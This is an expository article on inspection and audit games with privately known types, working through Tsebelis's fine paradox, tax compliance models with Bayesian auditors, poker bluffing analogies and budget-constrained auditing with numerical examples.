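# Audit and inspection games when the regulated party's type is private information

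## Inspection games and hidden types

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector, who wants a rule kept, and a regulated party, who would gain by breaking it if nobody looked. Inspecting costs money. The inspector may be a tax agency, a safety regulator or an outside evaluator of AI models, and the regulated party may be a taxpayer, a factory, an AI developer or an AI system. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out how often the inspector will audit and how often the regulated party will cheat. The problem is harder when some regulated parties are dangerous and others are harmless, and each knows which it is but the inspector does not.

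The subject grew out of arms control. In the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a longer series of events, such as earth tremors that might be forbidden nuclear tests. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, recast the problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Suppose there are two days and one inspection, and the inspector scores 1 for a catch, 0 if the smuggler gets through and one half if the smuggler never tries. Then the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability one third, and the smuggler should try that day with the same probability. If the inspector always inspected on the first day, the smuggler could wait and get through on the second.

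*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) explains that each stage of Dresher's game reduces to a two-by-two table in which the inspector chooses whether to inspect and the inspected party chooses whether to violate. Dresher assumed the game was zero-sum. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption, which matters because an audit that finds nothing can leave both sides worse off.

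### The two-by-two game

Suppose the law requires a firm to run a safeguard that costs *s* = 30. If the firm skips it undetected, the firm saves 30 and the public suffers harm of *h* = 50, which the inspector counts as a loss. An audit costs the inspector *c* = 10 and always reveals a violation in time to prevent the harm. A firm that is caught must pay for the safeguard and a fine of *F* = 20. Each cell below gives the inspector's payoff first and the firm's second.

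| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits | −10, −30 | −10, −50 |
| Inspector does not audit | 0, −30 | −50, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone. It is pure if both sides act with certainty, and mixed if at least one of them randomises. The game in this table has no pure equilibrium. If the inspector is certain to audit, the firm complies, since losing 30 is better than losing 50. But if the firm is certain to comply, the inspector saves 10 by not auditing. Without an audit the firm violates, and if the firm is certain to violate, the inspector audits, because losing 10 is better than losing 50.

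That leaves a mixed equilibrium, and the way to find it is to ask when each side is indifferent. A player who strictly preferred one action would simply take it, so both actions must pay the same for anyone who randomises. Let *a* be the probability of an audit. Violating costs the firm 50*a* on average and complying costs it 30, so the firm is indifferent when *a* = 30/50 = 0.6. Let *v* be the probability of a violation. Auditing costs the inspector 10 in either column, and not auditing costs 50*v* on average, so the inspector is indifferent when *v* = 10/50 = 0.2. In symbols:

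*v* = *c*/*h* and *a* = *s*/(*s* + *F*).

The firm's probability of violating depends only on the inspector's payoffs, and the inspector's probability of auditing depends only on the firm's, because each side's mix must keep the other indifferent between its options. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, finds the same pattern in a game between the American tax authority and a group of suspects, where the probability of cheating equals the cost of an audit divided by the benefit of stopping a cheat.

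The equilibrium is wasteful because the inspector audits a compliant firm in 48 cases out of 100 and misses a violation in 8. The firm loses 30 on average, the same as it would lose by always complying. These results assume that an audit costs less than the harm it averts. If *c* were above 50, the inspector would never audit and the firm would always violate, which is a pure equilibrium.

Real audits miss some violations. An audit of a violator finds the violation with probability *d*, the detection probability. A lower *d* makes each audit less of a deterrent to the firm and less useful to the inspector, so the audit rate rises to 0.6/*d* and the violation rate to 0.2/*d*. With *d* = 0.8, the inspector audits three times in four and the firm violates one time in four. If *d* is below 0.6, even auditing every time does not deter the firm. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004)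 derives a threshold of this form for states under an arms control treaty, where the ratio between the gain from an undetected violation and the sanction for a detected one determines how often an inspection may fail. Below, *d* equals 1 unless stated otherwise.

### The paradox about fines

Suppose a legislature finds a violation rate *v* of 0.2 too high and raises the fine *F* from 20 to 70. The audit rate falls to 30/(30 + 70) = 0.3. The violation rate stays at 0.2, because *F* does not appear in the formula for *v*.

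The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous with the example of drivers and traffic police. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argues that police respond to how much drivers speed. If a higher fine reduces speeding for a while, patrolling is no longer worthwhile, so the police patrol less and speeding returns. Predicting that a higher fine will reduce speeding treats the chance of meeting the police as fixed, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries and to rewards for good behaviour, which likewise reduce enforcement and leave the violation rate unchanged.

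Raising the fine from 20 to 70 also leaves the inspector no better off, since the average total cost per firm is 10 in both cases. Under the fine of 20, audits cost 6 and undetected violations cause 4 in harm. Under the fine of 70, audits cost 3, but undetected violations cause 7 in harm because a violator now escapes seven times in ten. Changing the inspector's payoffs would reduce violations. The violation rate would fall to 0.1 if the cost of an audit were halved to 5, or if the inspector came to regard the harm from a violation as 100 rather than 50. Tsebelis also concludes that changing how often people break a rule requires changing the payoffs of whoever monitors them.

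This result depends on the assumption that the inspector gains nothing from the fine itself. Avenhaus drops this assumption in a model of ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the transport association keeps the fines. In that model, the share of passengers who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces fare-dodging. If the inspector keeps the fine in the running example, catching a violator is worth 50 + *F* to the inspector. The violation rate is then 10/70, about 0.14, with the fine of 20, and 10/120, about 0.08, with the fine of 70.

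Several critics have attacked the paradox at or near this point. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent, and gives tax evasion as the clearest example. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game with findings from studies done mostly in Britain and concludes that severity may affect offending, though less reliably than incentives for people who keep the law. Tsebelis's empirical support was thin. He cited Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter. That finding is compatible with the paradox, but it could also reflect poor data. Experimenters can test directly whether people who play the game behave as the paradox predicts.

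The paradox therefore holds for an inspector who can adjust the audit rate when behaviour changes, and whose budget and satisfaction do not depend on the fines. This may describe a safety regulator whose fines go to the treasury, but it does not describe a transport company that keeps its penalty fares.

### What the inspector does not know about the firm

In the game so far, the firm hides only its choice of whether to run the safeguard, which the inspector cannot observe without an audit. Economists call this a hidden action. A hidden type is a fact about the firm that only the firm knows and that was already true before either side made a choice. For example, one plant stores a toxic solvent and the plant next door stores water-based paint. Each manager knows what is in the tanks, but the inspector does not, and no audit policy can change the contents.

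Tsebelis distinguishes "partition frequencies" from mixed strategies. Partition frequencies are probabilities that describe how the world happens to be divided, like the chance of rain, while mixed strategies are probabilities that rational players produce when they try to keep an opponent from outguessing them. The share of plants that store solvent is a partition frequency, but the share of those plants that lie about it is part of a strategy and will change when the audit rate changes. An inspector who treats last year's rate of lying as fixed therefore commits the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

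The line between type and action is less sharp than this suggests. Rasmusen points out that a mixed equilibrium can be read as describing a population in which one firm in five violates for certain, the other four comply for certain, and the inspector cannot tell which kind of firm he is facing. Rasmusen credits the careful version of this idea to John Harsanyi (1973). It answers the fair objection that a firm indifferent between violating and complying has no particular reason to violate with a probability of exactly 0.2. Differences between firms that are too small for the model to include can determine which ones violate. Tsebelis (1989) showed that his equilibrium survives small random differences in payoffs, and in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) he reached the same conclusion about penalties from a model in which both sides lack information.

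But a plant that stores only paint, unlike one that stores solvent, needs no safeguard and has nothing to save by cheating, so no audit rate could make it indifferent between complying and cheating. There may be many such plants. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification, observes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, and that this ought to influence what the inspector does. To take this into account, the inspector needs a way to reason about what kind of party it is inspecting.

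Suppose every plant must declare itself safe or hazardous, and only those that declare themselves hazardous must install the safeguard, which costs 30. Of 100 plants, 40 are hazardous, so before reading any declaration the inspector assigns each plant a prior probability *p* of 0.4 of being hazardous. A hazardous plant that declares itself safe is bluffing. A strategic plant bluffs whenever that leaves it better off, while an honest plant always tells the truth.

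The posterior is the inspector's probability after reading the declaration, and Bayes' rule is the arithmetic that leads from prior to posterior. If half of the hazardous plants bluff, 80 plants declare themselves safe: the 60 that really are safe and 20 that are not. The posterior for a plant that declares itself safe is therefore 20/80 = 0.25. With *b* for the probability that a hazardous plant bluffs,

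posterior = *pb* / (*pb* + 1 − *p*).

How much the inspector learns depends on *b*. If all 40 hazardous plants bluff, the outcome is pooling: every plant declares "safe" and the posterior probability that a plant is hazardous stays at 0.4. If none of them bluffs, the outcome is separating, and every plant that declares "safe" is safe. If half of them bluff, the outcome is semi-separating. A declaration of "hazardous" then proves that the plant is hazardous, while a declaration of "safe" lowers the probability of hazard below 0.4 but not to zero.

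In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type of each player does what is best for it given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the players' strategies. (When one player moves after seeing the other's move, as an auditor does, this is called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.) Suppose audits are free and the inspector checks every plant that claims to be safe. A hazardous plant then loses 50 by claiming to be safe and 30 by telling the truth, so it tells the truth. The inspector rightly believes every claim of safety, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a separating equilibrium.

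Truthful reporting breaks down when each audit costs 10. If every report of "safe" is true, audits waste money, so the inspector stops checking, and the regulated party then gains by lying. An inspector could avoid this problem with commitment, the ability to announce an audit policy and carry it out even when an audit is no longer worth its cost. A tax office has commitment if it promises to check 60 of every 100 returns and does so even in a year when it expects all of them to be honest. Rasmusen stresses that this differs from a mixed strategy, although both involve chance, because the office must go through with the costly audit of a taxpayer who has obeyed. Maschler's solution assumes an inspector who can announce a strategy in this way, and such an inspector does better than one who cannot.

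People can try to measure the quantities in these models. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the payoffs, so they can compare players' rates of auditing and bluffing with the predicted rates. Blind audits of AI models, in which one team plants a hidden flaw and other teams search for it without knowing what it is, provide evidence about the detection probability *d*. Tax offices and environmental regulators have records of real audits with real money at stake, though the type of an unaudited party usually stays unknown. For AI developers, legal texts and a short record of their use now show who may audit whom and whether the inspector has any power to commit.

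## The audit game with two hidden types

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, added hidden types to the audit game because of concern about unpaid American income tax. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) head Roscoe Egger had reported that the gap between tax owed and tax paid on legal incomes grew from $29 billion in 1973 to $87 billion in 1981. He also believed that fewer people were paying out of habit and more were weighing the odds of an audit. Economists had little advice for the IRS about this change because most of their models analyzed the taxpayer's decision and took the chance of an audit as given. Graetz and colleagues made the tax authority a player that reads each return before it decides whether to audit.

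Each taxpayer in their model has two hidden traits: income is either high or low, and the taxpayer is either strategic or honest. The model also applies to plants that must declare themselves safe or hazardous. A hazardous plant corresponds to a high-income taxpayer, a declaration of "safe" to a low-income return, and the safeguard that costs 30 to the extra tax.

The symbols below follow Graetz and colleagues, which means that the letter *p* changes its meaning:

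- *q* is the probability that a plant is hazardous (written *p* in the example of solvent and paint).
- *p* is the probability that a plant is strategic.
- α is the probability that a strategic hazardous plant bluffs by declaring itself safe.
- β is the probability that the inspector audits a declaration of "safe".

### From the draw to the audit

Chance moves first and fixes each plant's type. Let *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.4. Then, out of 1,000 plants, 500 are safe, 300 are hazardous and honest, and 200 are hazardous and strategic. Some safe plants are also strategic, but this makes no difference because a safe plant gains nothing by calling itself hazardous.

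The 500 safe plants then declare "safe", the 300 honest hazardous plants declare "hazardous" and install the safeguard, and the 200 strategic hazardous plants choose between the two. The inspector moves last, knowing the declaration but not the type. Auditing a declaration of "hazardous" would waste 10, since no plant makes that declaration falsely. The remaining unknowns are how often strategic hazardous plants declare "safe" and how often the inspector audits that declaration.

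By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that a plant declaring itself safe is hazardous is

μ = *pq*α / (*pq*α + 1 − *q*).

The numerator is the number of bluffers, and the denominator is that number plus the number of safe plants. If all 200 strategic hazardous plants bluff, μ is 200/700, or about 0.29.

An audit costs *c* = 10 and averts harm of *h* = 50 if the declaration is false, so on average it is worth 50μ − 10 to the inspector. The inspector's best response is to audit every declaration of "safe" when μ is above 0.2 and none when μ is below 0.2. At exactly 0.2 any audit rate is as good as any other. Setting μ equal to *c*/*h* and solving for α gives the bluffing rate at which the inspector is indifferent:

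α = (1 − *q*)*c* / [*pq*(*h* − *c*)].

A strategic hazardous plant faces the same costs as the firm in the game without types, so the audit rate at which it is indifferent is also the same:

β = *s* / (*s* + *F*) = 0.6.

It bluffs if β is below 0.6 and tells the truth if β is above 0.6.

With *q* = 0.5, the formula for α reduces to 0.25/*p*. At *p* = 0.4 the bluffing rate is 0.625, so 125 of the 200 strategic hazardous plants declare themselves safe. The inspector receives 625 declarations of "safe", of which 20% are false, and audits 375 of the 625.

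| Per 1,000 plants, with *q* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic hazardous plants | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Bluffing rate α | 1 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| False declarations | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Share of "safe" declarations that are false | 16.7% | 20% | 20% |
| Audit rate β | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Audits | 0 | 375 | 375 |
| False declarations that escape | 100 | 50 | 50 |
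| Inspector's total loss | 5,000 | 6,250 | 6,250 |

When *p* doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, twice as many plants are willing to lie, but each lies half as often, so false declarations stay at 12.5% of all plants. Reinganum and Wilde (1983) had already reported this offset in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*, and Graetz and colleagues drew a conclusion from it that they called provocative: if Egger was right that more taxpayers were becoming strategic, that alone would neither raise evasion nor give the IRS a reason to audit more.

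This is because bluffers need truthful declarations to hide among. The inspector is indifferent when one declaration in five is false, so the 500 safe plants, at four true declarations per bluff, can cover 125 bluffs. If there were more, the inspector would audit everyone and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile. The number of bluffs is therefore 125 however many plants would like to bluff, provided that at least 125 would.

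### Why the equilibrium is sometimes pure

At *p* = 0.2 there are only 100 strategic hazardous plants. Even if all of them bluff, only one in six declarations of "safe" is false, so an audit averts 8.3 in harm on average but costs 10. The inspector therefore audits nobody, and every strategic hazardous plant bluffs. Neither side would gain by changing its action, so this is a pure equilibrium.

At *p* = 0.4 the same actions are not an equilibrium. If all 200 strategic hazardous plants bluffed, the posterior would be 0.29 and the inspector would audit every declaration of "safe". No plant would then bluff, so the inspector would stop auditing and the plants would bluff again. Only a mixed equilibrium is therefore possible, as in the game without types.

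The switch comes where the formula for α gives exactly 1. The equilibrium is mixed if

*p* > (1 − *q*)*c* / [*q*(*h* − *c*)],

which is 0.25 in the example. At exactly 0.25 all 125 strategic hazardous plants bluff, the inspector is indifferent, and any audit rate from 0 to 0.6 is an equilibrium.

The pure equilibrium arises when strategic plants are scarce, audits are expensive, or few plants are hazardous. With *p* = 0.4, the inspector audits nobody once *q* falls below about 0.38. If *q* is 0.1, the inspector audits nobody even when every plant is strategic, since at most one declaration of "safe" in ten could be false. An inspector who never audits may therefore be responding correctly to cheaters who cheat every time but are too rare to be worth looking for.

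A strategic hazardous plant gains from bluffing in the equilibrium without audits, where a bluff saves it the full 30. In the mixed equilibrium, it loses 30 on average whether or not it bluffs, so it does no better than an honest hazardous plant. Up to *p* = 0.25, each additional strategic hazardous plant adds 50 in harm to the inspector's losses. Above that level, further strategic plants add nothing to those losses, because the rates of bluffing and auditing no longer depend on *p*.

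### The same arithmetic in poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn analysed a game with three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each of two players puts one unit into the pot and draws a card. They then take turns to bet one more unit or pass. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot; otherwise the higher card wins. If the first player passes and the second holds the 1, the second can win only by betting and getting the first to give up the pot. In Kuhn's solution, the second player makes this bluff one time in three.

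An opponent with the 2 must pay one unit to call for a pot of three, so calling breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff. Before the bet, the opponent knows only that the bettor is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3. The bettor always bets with the 3, so betting one time in three with the 1 makes one bet in four a bluff. If the bettor bluffed more often, the opponent would always call, and if the bettor bluffed less often, the opponent would always fold.

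Kuhn also varied the size of the bet relative to the ante, the initial stake. A larger bet gives the caller worse odds, so the caller tolerates more bluffs and the bluffing rate rises. But when the bet reaches twice the ante, bluffing stops and the solution becomes pure. By then the first player always passes with the 3, hoping to trap a bluffer. A bluff wins a pot of two antes from an opponent with the 2 and loses a bet of two antes to an opponent with the 3, so the bluffer no longer gains on average.

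Both players in Kuhn's game hide a card, but only one side of the audit game has a hidden type. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, study a closer match, which they call Basic Endgame. One player privately draws a card that is certain to win or certain to lose, and then bets or checks. The other player, who has no private information, calls or folds. A winning card corresponds to a plant that really is safe, a bet to a declaration of "safe", and a call to an audit.

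*Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) presents a simple classroom game of this kind. In the version Turocy describes in *Covering Your Posterior*, both players put $1 into the pot, and one of them draws an ace or a king with equal probability. That player may raise by $1 or fold. If the player raises, the opponent may call or fold, and a called raise wins with an ace and loses with a king. The opponent again pays one to win three, and so is indifferent between calling and folding when three raises in four are made with an ace. Since the informed player always raises with an ace, this means raising with a king one time in three. The opponent calls two raises in three, which makes a player with a king indifferent between raising and folding.

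Ferguson and Ferguson give the general bluffing rate as a product of two ratios, and the audit game has the same structure:

bluffing rate in poker = (bet / pot after the bet) × (winning cards / losing cards)

α = [*c* / (*h* − *c*)] × [(1 − *q*) / *pq*].

The left-hand ratio in each product is the number of bluffs per genuine claim that makes the other side indifferent. It is one third in stripped-down poker and one quarter in the audit game. The right-hand ratio is the number of genuine claims per potential bluffer. If the product exceeds 1, every potential bluffer can bluff without making it worthwhile for the other side to challenge. The informed player then always bets and the other player always folds, as the inspector does when *p* is below 0.25.

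How often the caller should call does not depend on how common winning cards are, but Ferguson and Ferguson warn that the caller must first check which case applies. The same holds for an inspector. The correct audit rate is 0.6 whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.9, so the inspector does not need a precise estimate of *p*. But an inspector who wrongly places *p* below 0.25 will audit nobody while up to 400 plants in the example are ready to lie. The solution also requires both players to agree on the chance of a winning card, which Ferguson and Ferguson say would be remarkable in poker. An inspector and a regulated industry have no obvious reason to agree on *p* either.

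Callers must also infer how likely a raiser is to hold an ace. When Turocy's students saw only counts of who had raised with which card, they bluffed too much and callers didn't punish it. When Turocy displayed the posterior probability that a raiser held an ace, the share of raises backed by an ace stayed close to three quarters. Bluffing seems to stay at its equilibrium rate only if somebody does the calculation callers need to punish excess bluffing.

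The analogy with poker fails in one respect, because a safe plant gains nothing from being audited. A poker player profits from bluffing because it makes opponents more likely to call when the player holds a winning card. In stripped-down poker, a player with a king loses $1 on average with or without the bluff, while a player with an ace wins more than the ante on average because the opponent calls two times in three. If audits are a nuisance, a safe plant would prefer that nobody bluffed.

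### Audits that miss violations

Graetz and colleagues assume that an audit always discovers true income, though they knew this overstated what audits detect. Even the intensive line-by-line audits that the IRS used for research could miss concealed cash income. Kasper and Alm observe that most existing work ignores the possibility that an audit fails to detect everything.

Let the detection probability *d* now fall below 1. As in the game without types, deterrence requires β*d* to reach 0.6, and the inspector is indifferent when μ = 0.2/*d*. The bluffing rate becomes

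α = (1 − *q*)*c* / [*pq*(*dh* − *c*)].

At *d* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.4, the bluffing rate rises from 0.625 to 0.83.

At *d* = 0.5, no audit rate deters bluffing. Even a plant certain to be audited loses an average of 25 by bluffing, compared with 30 by telling the truth, so every strategic hazardous plant bluffs. Whether the inspector audits depends on how many such plants there are, because an audit's expected benefit exceeds its cost only if μ is above 0.4.

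| *d* = 0.5, per 1,000 plants | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| False declarations | 200 | 400 |
| Posterior μ | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Inspector's choice | Audit nobody | Audit every "safe" declaration |
| Violations found | 0 | 200 |
| Inspector's total loss | 10,000 | 19,000 |

Both equilibria are pure, but they would look very different to an observer. At *p* = 0.8 the inspector carries out 900 audits, finds 200 violations and changes nobody's behaviour. The audits only find violations that have already happened, and they are barely profitable, since the loss without any audits would be 20,000. At *p* = 0.4 even finding past violations is not worthwhile. A high audit rate with many violations found is therefore poor evidence that audits deter violations.

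Deterrence can also fail because the inspector has no reason to audit, even when enough audits would deter bluffing. At *d* = 0.65, auditing 92% of "safe" declarations would be enough. But at *p* = 0.4, each audit would then avert only 9.3 in harm on average, even if every strategic hazardous plant bluffed. Since an audit costs 10, the inspector does not audit, and all 200 of these plants, knowing this, bluff. For this population, the inspector has a reason to audit only if audits catch at least 70% of false declarations.

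A higher fine has more effect here than in the game with perfect audits. Suppose *F* rises from 20 to 70 while *d* stays at 0.5. Deterrence now requires β*d* to reach only 0.3, which the inspector can reach by auditing 60% of "safe" declarations. At *p* = 0.8 the equilibrium becomes mixed and the bluffing rate falls from 1 to 0.83. The paradox that fines do not affect violations holds within the mixed equilibrium, but a fine that makes deterrence possible can move the game from the pure equilibrium to the mixed one. At *p* = 0.4 the larger fine has no effect, because the inspector still has no reason to audit.

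### Fines, costs and the share of hazardous plants

With perfect audits and a mixed equilibrium, a higher fine reduces violations only if the inspector counts the fine as a gain, as in the model of ticket checks in Munich. The tax authority in Graetz and colleagues' model does, because it maximises revenue, including fines, minus the cost of audits. If the unpaid tax is 30 and the fine is 20, catching a false return brings in 50, as in the running example. Raising the fine to 70 increases this to 100. False returns then fall from 125 to 56 per 1,000 and the audit rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but no finite fine would eliminate evasion.

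For the safety inspector, whose fines go to the treasury, false declarations stay at 125. Graetz and colleagues get the same result when they replace revenue as the goal with the amount of hidden income that audits uncover. They preferred the revenue goal but conceded that others might be equally reasonable, so their finding that fines reduce evasion depends on that choice.

A similar problem affects their most surprising result, that higher taxes on high incomes reduce evasion. A higher tax makes cheating more attractive, but it also makes catching a cheat more lucrative, and in equilibrium the effect on the auditor dominates. The result depends on the taxpayer's gain being the tax authority's loss. If the safeguard cost 60 instead of 30, a hazardous plant would gain more from lying, but the harm would still be 50. The inspector would have to audit 75% of "safe" declarations instead of 60%,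 and false declarations would remain at 125. The tax result therefore does not apply to safety unless more expensive safeguards also prevent greater harm.

The effects of a change in audit cost carry over to the game with hidden types. If the cost rises from 10 to 12.5, an audit must be more likely to catch a false declaration to be worthwhile, so false declarations rise from 125 to 167. The inspector still audits 60% of "safe" declarations, but there are now more of them, so the number of audits rises from 375 to 400. But with *p* = 0.4, once an audit costs more than about 14.3, the inspector stops auditing and all 200 strategic hazardous plants bluff.

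Raising the share of hazardous plants, *q*, from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces false declarations from 125 to 100 and audits from 375 to 300. There are then fewer safe plants for hazardous ones to hide among, so each strategic hazardous plant must bluff less often. The number of false declarations is therefore a poor guide to which of two industries is more hazardous.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

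The model so far assumes that an audit costs a truthful plant nothing. Graetz and colleagues instead assume that every audited taxpayer bears a cost, such as an accountant's fee. Suppose an audit costs any plant 10 in lost production. An audited bluffer now loses 60 instead of 50, so an audit rate of 0.5 is enough to deter bluffing. The bluffing rate does not change, because the inspector's payoffs have not changed. Safe plants bear part of the cost of deterrence, but they still do not call themselves hazardous, because a 0.5 chance of losing 10 is better than a certain loss of 30.

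Attitudes to risk also change only the audit rate. Graetz and colleagues allow taxpayers to be risk-averse, which makes bluffing less attractive, so an audit rate below 0.6 is enough. They also assume that each taxpayer's income is drawn independently, which is more doubtful outside taxation. If one plant is hazardous, others with the same owner or supplier may well be too, so an audit of one would give information about the rest.

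The most fragile assumption is that the inspector can afford every audit that is worth its cost. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, begin with two taxpayers and a tax authority that can audit only one, then extend the model to a large population. They find that if the budget cannot cover all the audits the authority wants, then generally every strategic high-income taxpayer cheats.

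In the running example, the mixed equilibrium needs 375 audits per 1,000 plants. Suppose the inspector can afford only 300. If all 200 strategic hazardous plants bluff, 700 plants declare "safe" and each faces an audit with probability 0.43. That is below 0.6, so the strategic hazardous plants do better by bluffing. The inspector spends the whole budget, finds 86 violations and has a total loss of about 8,700, compared with 6,250 without a budget limit. As in the case where audits miss half of all violations and the inspector audits everyone, the inspector does many audits without deterring any bluffing.

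A limited budget also makes each plant's best choice depend on what the others do. Each additional bluffer takes up some of the inspector's audits and makes bluffing safer for the rest, which Graetz and colleagues call a congestion effect. With 400 audits available, the example has more than one equilibrium. If 125 plants bluff, the inspector can audit 60% of "safe" declarations and the mixed equilibrium holds. If all 200 bluff, 400 audits cover only 57% of the declarations, so bluffing remains worthwhile. Graetz and colleagues note that in surveys, people who know tax evaders are more likely to evade tax themselves. Researchers usually explain this by psychology or social norms, but congestion would produce the same pattern among people who care only about money.

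Graetz and colleagues (1986) play down the complete collapse of compliance. They attribute it largely to the assumption that income takes only two values, so a taxpayer decides only whether to cheat. When income can take any value in a range, a smaller budget increases cheating gradually. They also point out that the IRS can move money into audits from its other activities, so a limit on the total budget need not limit audits.

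The reassuring conclusion about eroding honesty may not hold when the inspector's budget is limited. Graetz and colleagues warn against basing policy on it, partly because a rise in the number of strategic taxpayers could make an adequate budget inadequate. Suppose the inspector can afford 450 audits. At *p* = 0.4, if all 200 strategic hazardous plants bluffed, the inspector could audit 64% of "safe" declarations, so universal bluffing would not last. At *p* = 0.8, if all 400 bluffed, the audits would cover only half of the 900 declarations. Universal bluffing is then an equilibrium, with a loss of 14,500 instead of 6,250. The mixed equilibrium still exists, but the model does not guarantee that the plants and the inspector will reach it.

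## Many types, honest reporters and refused inspections

Few plants are simply safe or hazardous. One may store a single tonne of solvent and another three, and a manager who wants to save money can report only part of the stock. Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance*, solved the audit game for taxpayers whose income can take any value in a range and a tax authority that cannot commit to an audit policy. As in the two-type game of Graetz and colleagues, the authority randomises because it is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. But taxpayers now choose how much income to hide, and in equilibrium all of them hide some.

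### Everyone hides the same amount

Suppose plants store between 1 and 3 tonnes of solvent, and every amount in that range is equally common. The running example's values of 30 for the safeguard, 50 for the harm and 20 for the fine now apply per tonne, while an audit still costs 10. Let *y* be the amount a plant holds, *x* the amount it declares, and β(*x*) the probability that the inspector audits a declaration of *x*.

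An audit averts harm of 50(*y* − *x*), so the inspector is indifferent only if *y* − *x* = 10/50 = 0.2. If the plants declaring some amount hid more than that, the inspector would audit all of them, and they would do better to tell the truth. If they hid less, the inspector would audit none of them, and plants with more solvent would switch to that declaration. Every plant therefore hides 0.2 tonnes, which is *c*/*h*, the ratio that gave the violation rate in the game without types.

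The audit rate follows from the plant's side. Declaring slightly more costs 30 per tonne in safeguards. It saves 50β(*x*) in expected payments after an audit, and it also moves the plant to a declaration that the inspector audits less often. At the best declaration the cost equals the two savings:

30 = 50β(*x*) − 50β′(*x*)(*y* − *x*),

where β′(*x*) is the slope of the audit rate. With *y* − *x* = 0.2 this becomes β′(*x*) = 5β(*x*) − 3.

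To solve this equation we need the audit rate at one point, and the top of the range supplies it. Plants with 3 tonnes declare 2.8. A plant that declared more than 2.8 would be hiding less than 0.2, so the inspector would not audit it. If declarations of 2.8 drew audits, a plant with 3 tonnes could avoid them by declaring a fraction more. The audit rate at 2.8 must therefore be zero, which gives

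β(*x*) = 0.6 × [1 − e^(−5(2.8 − *x*))].

| Tonnes held | Tonnes declared | Audit rate | Plant's expected cost | Cost of telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 84 | 90 |
| 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 83.4 | 87 |
| 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 79.7 | 81 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 74.5 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 30 | 30 |

The audit rate falls as the declared amount rises, so each plant has a reason to stop at one particular declaration. The audit rate for low declarations is close to the familiar 0.6, at which a plant gains nothing by lying. Lying is most profitable for the plants with the most solvent.

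The equilibrium is fully separating even though every declaration is false. An inspector who reads "2.5" knows that the plant holds 2.7 tonnes, but still audits it almost half the time. The audit gives the inspector no new information and serves only to recover the missing 0.2 tonnes and deter larger lies.

The paradox about fines still holds unless the inspector keeps the money. If the fine rises from 20 to 70, audit rates halve and every plant still hides 0.2 tonnes. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) sets out this model for a tax authority that does keep the fines. There, the hidden amount is the cost of an audit divided by what an audit recovers per unit hidden, including the fine. As in the two-type game, attitudes to risk affect only the audit rate. The authority also has a fixed budget, which works like a higher audit cost. If money is so short that an extra audit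 is worth twice what it costs, everyone hides twice as much. Compliance therefore declines gradually as the budget shrinks, instead of collapsing suddenly as in the two-type game.

The finding that everyone hides the same amount depends on the fixed cost per audit. *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) lets the authority choose how much effort to put into checking each return, and finds that people with higher incomes under-report less. If additional effort becomes steadily more expensive, the authority will check a low return thoroughly only if it expects to find a lot of hidden income. High returns get little effort, so a small hidden amount is enough to justify it. This holds among people who look alike to the authority. The result reverses between groups, where those with better opportunities for high income under-report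 more and face more checks.

### Declarations that nobody is expected to make

The inspector can apply Bayes' rule only to declarations that some plants make in equilibrium. After any other declaration, the modeler is free to choose the inspector's belief, and that choice can determine whether a plant would try the declaration. Game theorists call these off-equilibrium-path beliefs.

They make no difference in the separating equilibrium. The inspector would certainly audit a plant that declared less than 0.8 tonnes, because it would be hiding more than 0.2 however much it held, and would leave alone a plant that declared more than 2.8, because it would be hiding less than 0.2.

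But the same game has other equilibria, and these do depend on such beliefs. Suppose all plants with 2.8 to 3 tonnes declare 2.7, all plants with 2.6 to 2.8 declare 2.5, and so on down the range. The plants making each declaration still hide 0.2 tonnes on average, so the inspector is still willing to randomise. Audit rates of 0.2 at 2.7 and 0.47 at 2.5, with higher rates further down, keep each plant in its group. No plant declares 2.65, but one with 2.8 tonnes would if it expected an audit rate below one third, so the inspector must be ready to audit that declaration at least that often. Auditing it that often is rational only if the inspector would believe that a plant declaring 2.65 holds at least 2.85 tonnes.

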